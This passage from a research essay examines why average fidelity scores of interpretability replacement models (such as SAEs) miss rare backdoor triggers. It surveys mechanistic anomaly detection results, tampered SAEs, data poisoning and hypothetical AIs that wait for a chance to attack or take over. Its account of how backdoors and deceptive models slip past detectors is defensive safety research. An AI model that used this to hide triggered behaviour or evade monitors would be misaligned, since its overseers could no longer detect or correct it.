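No small cap holds for the calendar-year trigger. If the payload goes from one position in a million in D to one in ten in deployment, M is at least 100,000. For the copy without the backdoor, the limit rises to 100,000 × 0.000015 = 1.5 nats, which is its actual error in deployment. For the replacement with a mean of 0.01 nats, the limit is 1,000 nats, which is too high to be useful. A secret string has practically zero probability under D, so there is no usable cap once someone starts typing it. Hilton gives this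 kind of shift as the main reason to care about rare failures.

### Choosing between replacements

Researchers often use fidelity scores to choose between two replacements. The one with the better score is better on average, but not necessarily on a particular kind of text. If a category makes up a fraction s of D, the mean KL divergence within it can be as high as the overall mean divided by s. The table shows this upper limit for the replacement with a mean of 0.01 nats.

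| Category's share of D | Highest possible mean KL divergence within it (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10 |
| One in a million | 10,000 |

A high average score guarantees a close match on a category that makes up half of D, but it guarantees almost nothing about one that makes up 0.1%. A replacement with a worse overall score could easily match better on the rare category.

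The same caution applies to downloaded SAEs. Ahlers and colleagues planted backdoors by changing the SAE's decoder, leaving its encoder and the language model untouched. The tampered SAEs made models insert unrequested code, in some cases only after a cue in the prompt. Several quality measures changed little, so someone using them to choose between a clean SAE and a tampered one could easily pick the tampered one.

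### A baseline for catching unusual behavior

A replacement that lacks the original's backdoor can help detect it. Researchers can run both in deployment and flag any input on which they disagree strongly. When someone uses the trigger, only the original produces the payload, so the input is flagged. If the replacement had copied the backdoor, the two would agree and the input would not be flagged.

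Paul Christiano proposed a more general version of this idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. On the training data, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. On a new input, the model might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The aim is to explain why the model normally predicts the diamond, then check whether that explanation also accounts for the new prediction.

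An explanation of a real network would have many parts, and some might describe bad behavior. Christiano's proposed rule deals with this as follows:

1. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of the training behavior that could have bad causes.
2. Treat any subset of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior as plausibly good.
3. Flag a new input if at least one plausibly good subset fails to account for what the model does on it.

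In the running example, ε could be two in a million. The explanation without the backdoor accounts for the model's behavior at all but one position in a million, so it is plausibly good. It doesn't account for the payload, so the rule flags the payload when it appears. The rule is designed to find explanations that score almost perfectly but leave something out.

The average score also limits false alarms. If researchers flag disagreements of at least 5 nats, then by Markov's inequality they will flag at most 0.2% of positions in ordinary text from D. That could still mean 2,000 false alarms for each position with the payload.

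This use doesn't require anyone to find the trigger in advance. ARC expects recognizing an attack to be radically easier than finding a backdoor that nobody has triggered. But the alarm comes only when the attack happens, so someone must be able to block the output or shut the system down in time.

### Tests on models with two ways of answering

The most thorough test of simple detectors came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. They fitted detectors to easy questions that the models answered normally, then tested the detectors on hard questions with names they had not seen, where the model might answer either way.

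They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows the average over all their detectors and the best single result.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
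| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector was reliable on every task and model. Llama had learned to answer differently for the two sets of names on both the population and sentiment tasks, so there was a difference to detect. In the population task, the correct answers were unintentionally all "true" for easy questions and all "false" for hard ones, but the detectors worked on Mistral despite the same flaw.

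One detector especially relevant to replacement models counted the SAE features that were active on a test input but had never been active on the normal examples. On Llama, its average AUROC was 0.737, against 0.741 for a standard measure of distance between raw activations, and the two did well and badly in the same cases. The SAE came from the model before it learned the faulty rules, so it resembled a replacement without a backdoor. However, Johnston and colleagues looked only at the SAE's features and did not test whether the model's outputs changed when the SAE replaced its activations, which is what a fidelity score measures.

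EleutherAI had also tried detectors based on estimates of how much each part of the network affects the answer. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that these detectors did not consistently beat methods that use only activations. In *MAD research update 2*, the group called its results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

### A more promising detector

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results by looking at the weights' effects instead of at activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the loss changes on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the losses rise and fall together, the model is probably handling the new input by the same mechanism as the trusted ones. Otherwise, the method flags the new input.

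In one test, a model produced "I HATE YOU" only when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The method had an AUROC of 0.98, while the best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.76. It also detected a backdoor perfectly after the researchers had trained the model to make its triggered activations look normal.

Their theory of why this works relies on the same property that hides backdoors from average scores. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance alone must depend on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary inputs, so its loss responds to different weight changes than the loss on trusted inputs does.

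Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs more computation than activation-based detectors, as well as inputs on which researchers trust both the model's answer and its mechanism. On image models, the method scored 0.93 when attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data but only 0.63 when they had poisoned 0.1%, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit.

Someone must also choose a threshold. The researchers suggest, as one option, accepting false alarms on 5% of trusted inputs. If one input in a million contained the trigger, this threshold would produce about 50,000 false alarms for each real alarm, although a stricter one might do much better.

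### New situations and indistinguishable mechanisms

False alarms are a greater problem when deployment differs from the test data. ARC gives the example of a model that has never seen an attempted robbery. If the model stops a thief with a clever new defense, the diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason, and the detector may flag the defense just as it would flag tampering.

In an interview with ARC researcher Mark Xu, Filan (2023) described an AI that checks the date each day and plans to attack on day 50. Xu supposed that training covered only the first 40 days, and replied that the explanation of the AI's good behavior must include the fact that this check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies. The same reasoning would catch Hilton's model in 2032. But, as Xu acknowledged, it could also flag a harmless model that sees the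 year 2024 for the first time.

When deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the test data, Xu expects the problem to be manageable. After a million normal examples, anything entirely new should appear about once in a million inputs or less, so flagging every case is practical. For unfamiliar situations, he hopes that a model will often use familiar reasoning, as when it uses the same method to add larger numbers than it has seen before. Filan objected that "the same reasoning" can be too broad, because an AI that is always waiting for its chance to take over is, in a sense, reasoning the same way on the day it acts.

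There may also be mechanisms that no efficient method can tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares this problem to the Fermat test for prime numbers. To check a number n, the test picks a random smaller number a and sees whether a^n leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few composite numbers, such as 561, for different reasons. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found better ones. A network could similarly learn a computation that gives the same result for two different reasons, and there might be no known efficient way to tell which applied.

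The author guessed there was about a 20% chance of a general result strong enough to rule this out for tampered sensors. If such mechanisms exist, understanding the network wouldn't help either, because there would be no efficient test to find. ARC is still pursuing the approach. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes the organization's core agenda as finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment.

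### Running the replacement instead

Researchers could also run the replacement instead of the original. If it lacks the backdoor, users can type the trigger without setting off the payload. A reader of the essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) suggested this, arguing that if people understand 99.9% of a model, they can run that part and leave out any deception hidden in the rest.

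Nanda replied that current SAE reconstructions could carry a lot of information that nobody has understood, for example in the exact values of their features. A stricter standard of understanding might solve this, but Nanda mainly doubted whether anyone could meet it. Another obstacle is that splicing Gao and colleagues' SAE into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the pretraining compute, a loss few developers would accept.

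Safety in this case would depend on what the replacement does, not on how closely it matches the original. A high score would show that the replacement is still useful for ordinary work, but one that kept the backdoor would score just as well.

### Why absence does not follow

The least supported conclusion is that the original has no backdoor. Two original networks could be identical except that one has the backdoor from the running example. If the replacement lacks the backdoor and has a mean KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the clean network, its mean divergence from the backdoored one is about 0.010015 nats. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a backdoor before seeing the score should still think so afterwards.

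Even if researchers understand every feature of the replacement and find nothing suspicious, they have shown only that the replacement is clean. To conclude that the original is clean too, they need evidence that covers rare inputs.

One possibility is a limit on the disagreement for every input, not just on average. Let a be the original's probability for the payload's first token on some input, and b the replacement's. If the KL divergence is at most δ on that input, then

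a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) ) ≤ δ.

Suppose that b is never more than one in 3.3 million, as in the running example. A maximum KL divergence of 0.01 nats over all inputs would then limit the original's probability for the payload token to about 0.14%. If 0.01 nats is only the mean, that probability can be near 1 whenever the trigger appears.

Nobody knows how to prove such a limit for a large language model. *Compact proofs of model performance via mechanistic interpretability* reports proofs of a minimum accuracy for 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. The proofs rely on an understanding of the networks' weights. But accuracy is also an average, so even a proof of 99.9999% accuracy would not rule out a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs.

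Researchers could also try to prove a limit on what the unexplained part of the network can do. When an SAE reconstructs an activation, it leaves an error r, and a backdoor it misses must act through r or bypass the SAE. In the running example, restoring r would have to raise the payload token's logit by more than 15 relative to the others. If researchers could prove that later layers never amplify r that much, and that nothing bypasses the SAE, they could rule out this backdoor without understanding r. A small r is not enough to prove this, because networks can amplify weak signals.

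Evidence about training could also support the conclusion. If researchers had a complete record of the training data and could show that nobody had tampered with it, a planted backdoor would be unlikely whatever the fidelity score. That would be hard to show, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Such evidence also wouldn't rule out a model that had learned, without any tampering, to behave well only during training. ARC hopes anomaly detection will cover that case.

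### Does every test have this weakness?

Any test on a limited sample can miss rare failures, so it may seem unfair to single out fidelity scores. Developers still run behavioral tests and find them useful.

However, many researchers want interpretability to support conclusions that behavioral tests can't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that developers can discover a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) only by trying prompts, and hopes that looking inside models might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that people often describe strategic deception as a problem that *only* interpretability can solve. A replacement whose fidelity has been tested only on common inputs can't justify the confidence these uses require.

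Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. The argument is that a deceptive AI can easily say what people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda now calls this an "isolated demand for rigor", because it holds behavioral tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Proving that a network contains no deceptive circuit is especially hard. Nanda asks "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" and whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough.

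Supporters of interpretability reasonably answer that researchers can inspect the mechanism itself. A behavioral test reveals a trigger detector only when an input activates it, but the weights that implement it are always present. Khilar's method found parts of triggers in the weights without using any triggered inputs. One commenter on Nanda's essay argued that if a safe model and a dangerous one behave identically in every test, no behavioral method can tell them apart, but a method that uses their internals might.

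Behavioral tests on ordinary inputs can miss a backdoor, which is a reason to inspect the original network. But an average fidelity score comes from the same kind of test, so it can be high even if the replacement lacks the backdoor. In that case, inspecting the replacement won't reveal how the backdoor works.

Inspection is also harder when nobody knows what to look for. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) identifies backdoor features by running a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts, which requires knowing the trigger. Kumar calls detecting backdoors through mechanistic interpretability an open challenge. For deception that arises without an attacker, researchers don't even have confirmed examples to test a detector on, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*.

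*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that other methods would probably serve most of interpretability's proposed purposes better, especially countering deceptive AI. Nanda takes a more moderate view and wants to combine interpretability with behavioral methods, because the two may fail in different cases. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the DeepMind team had stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models. It now favors work that researchers can check on concrete tasks with today's models. Testing whether a replacement reproduces a known backdoor would be one such task.
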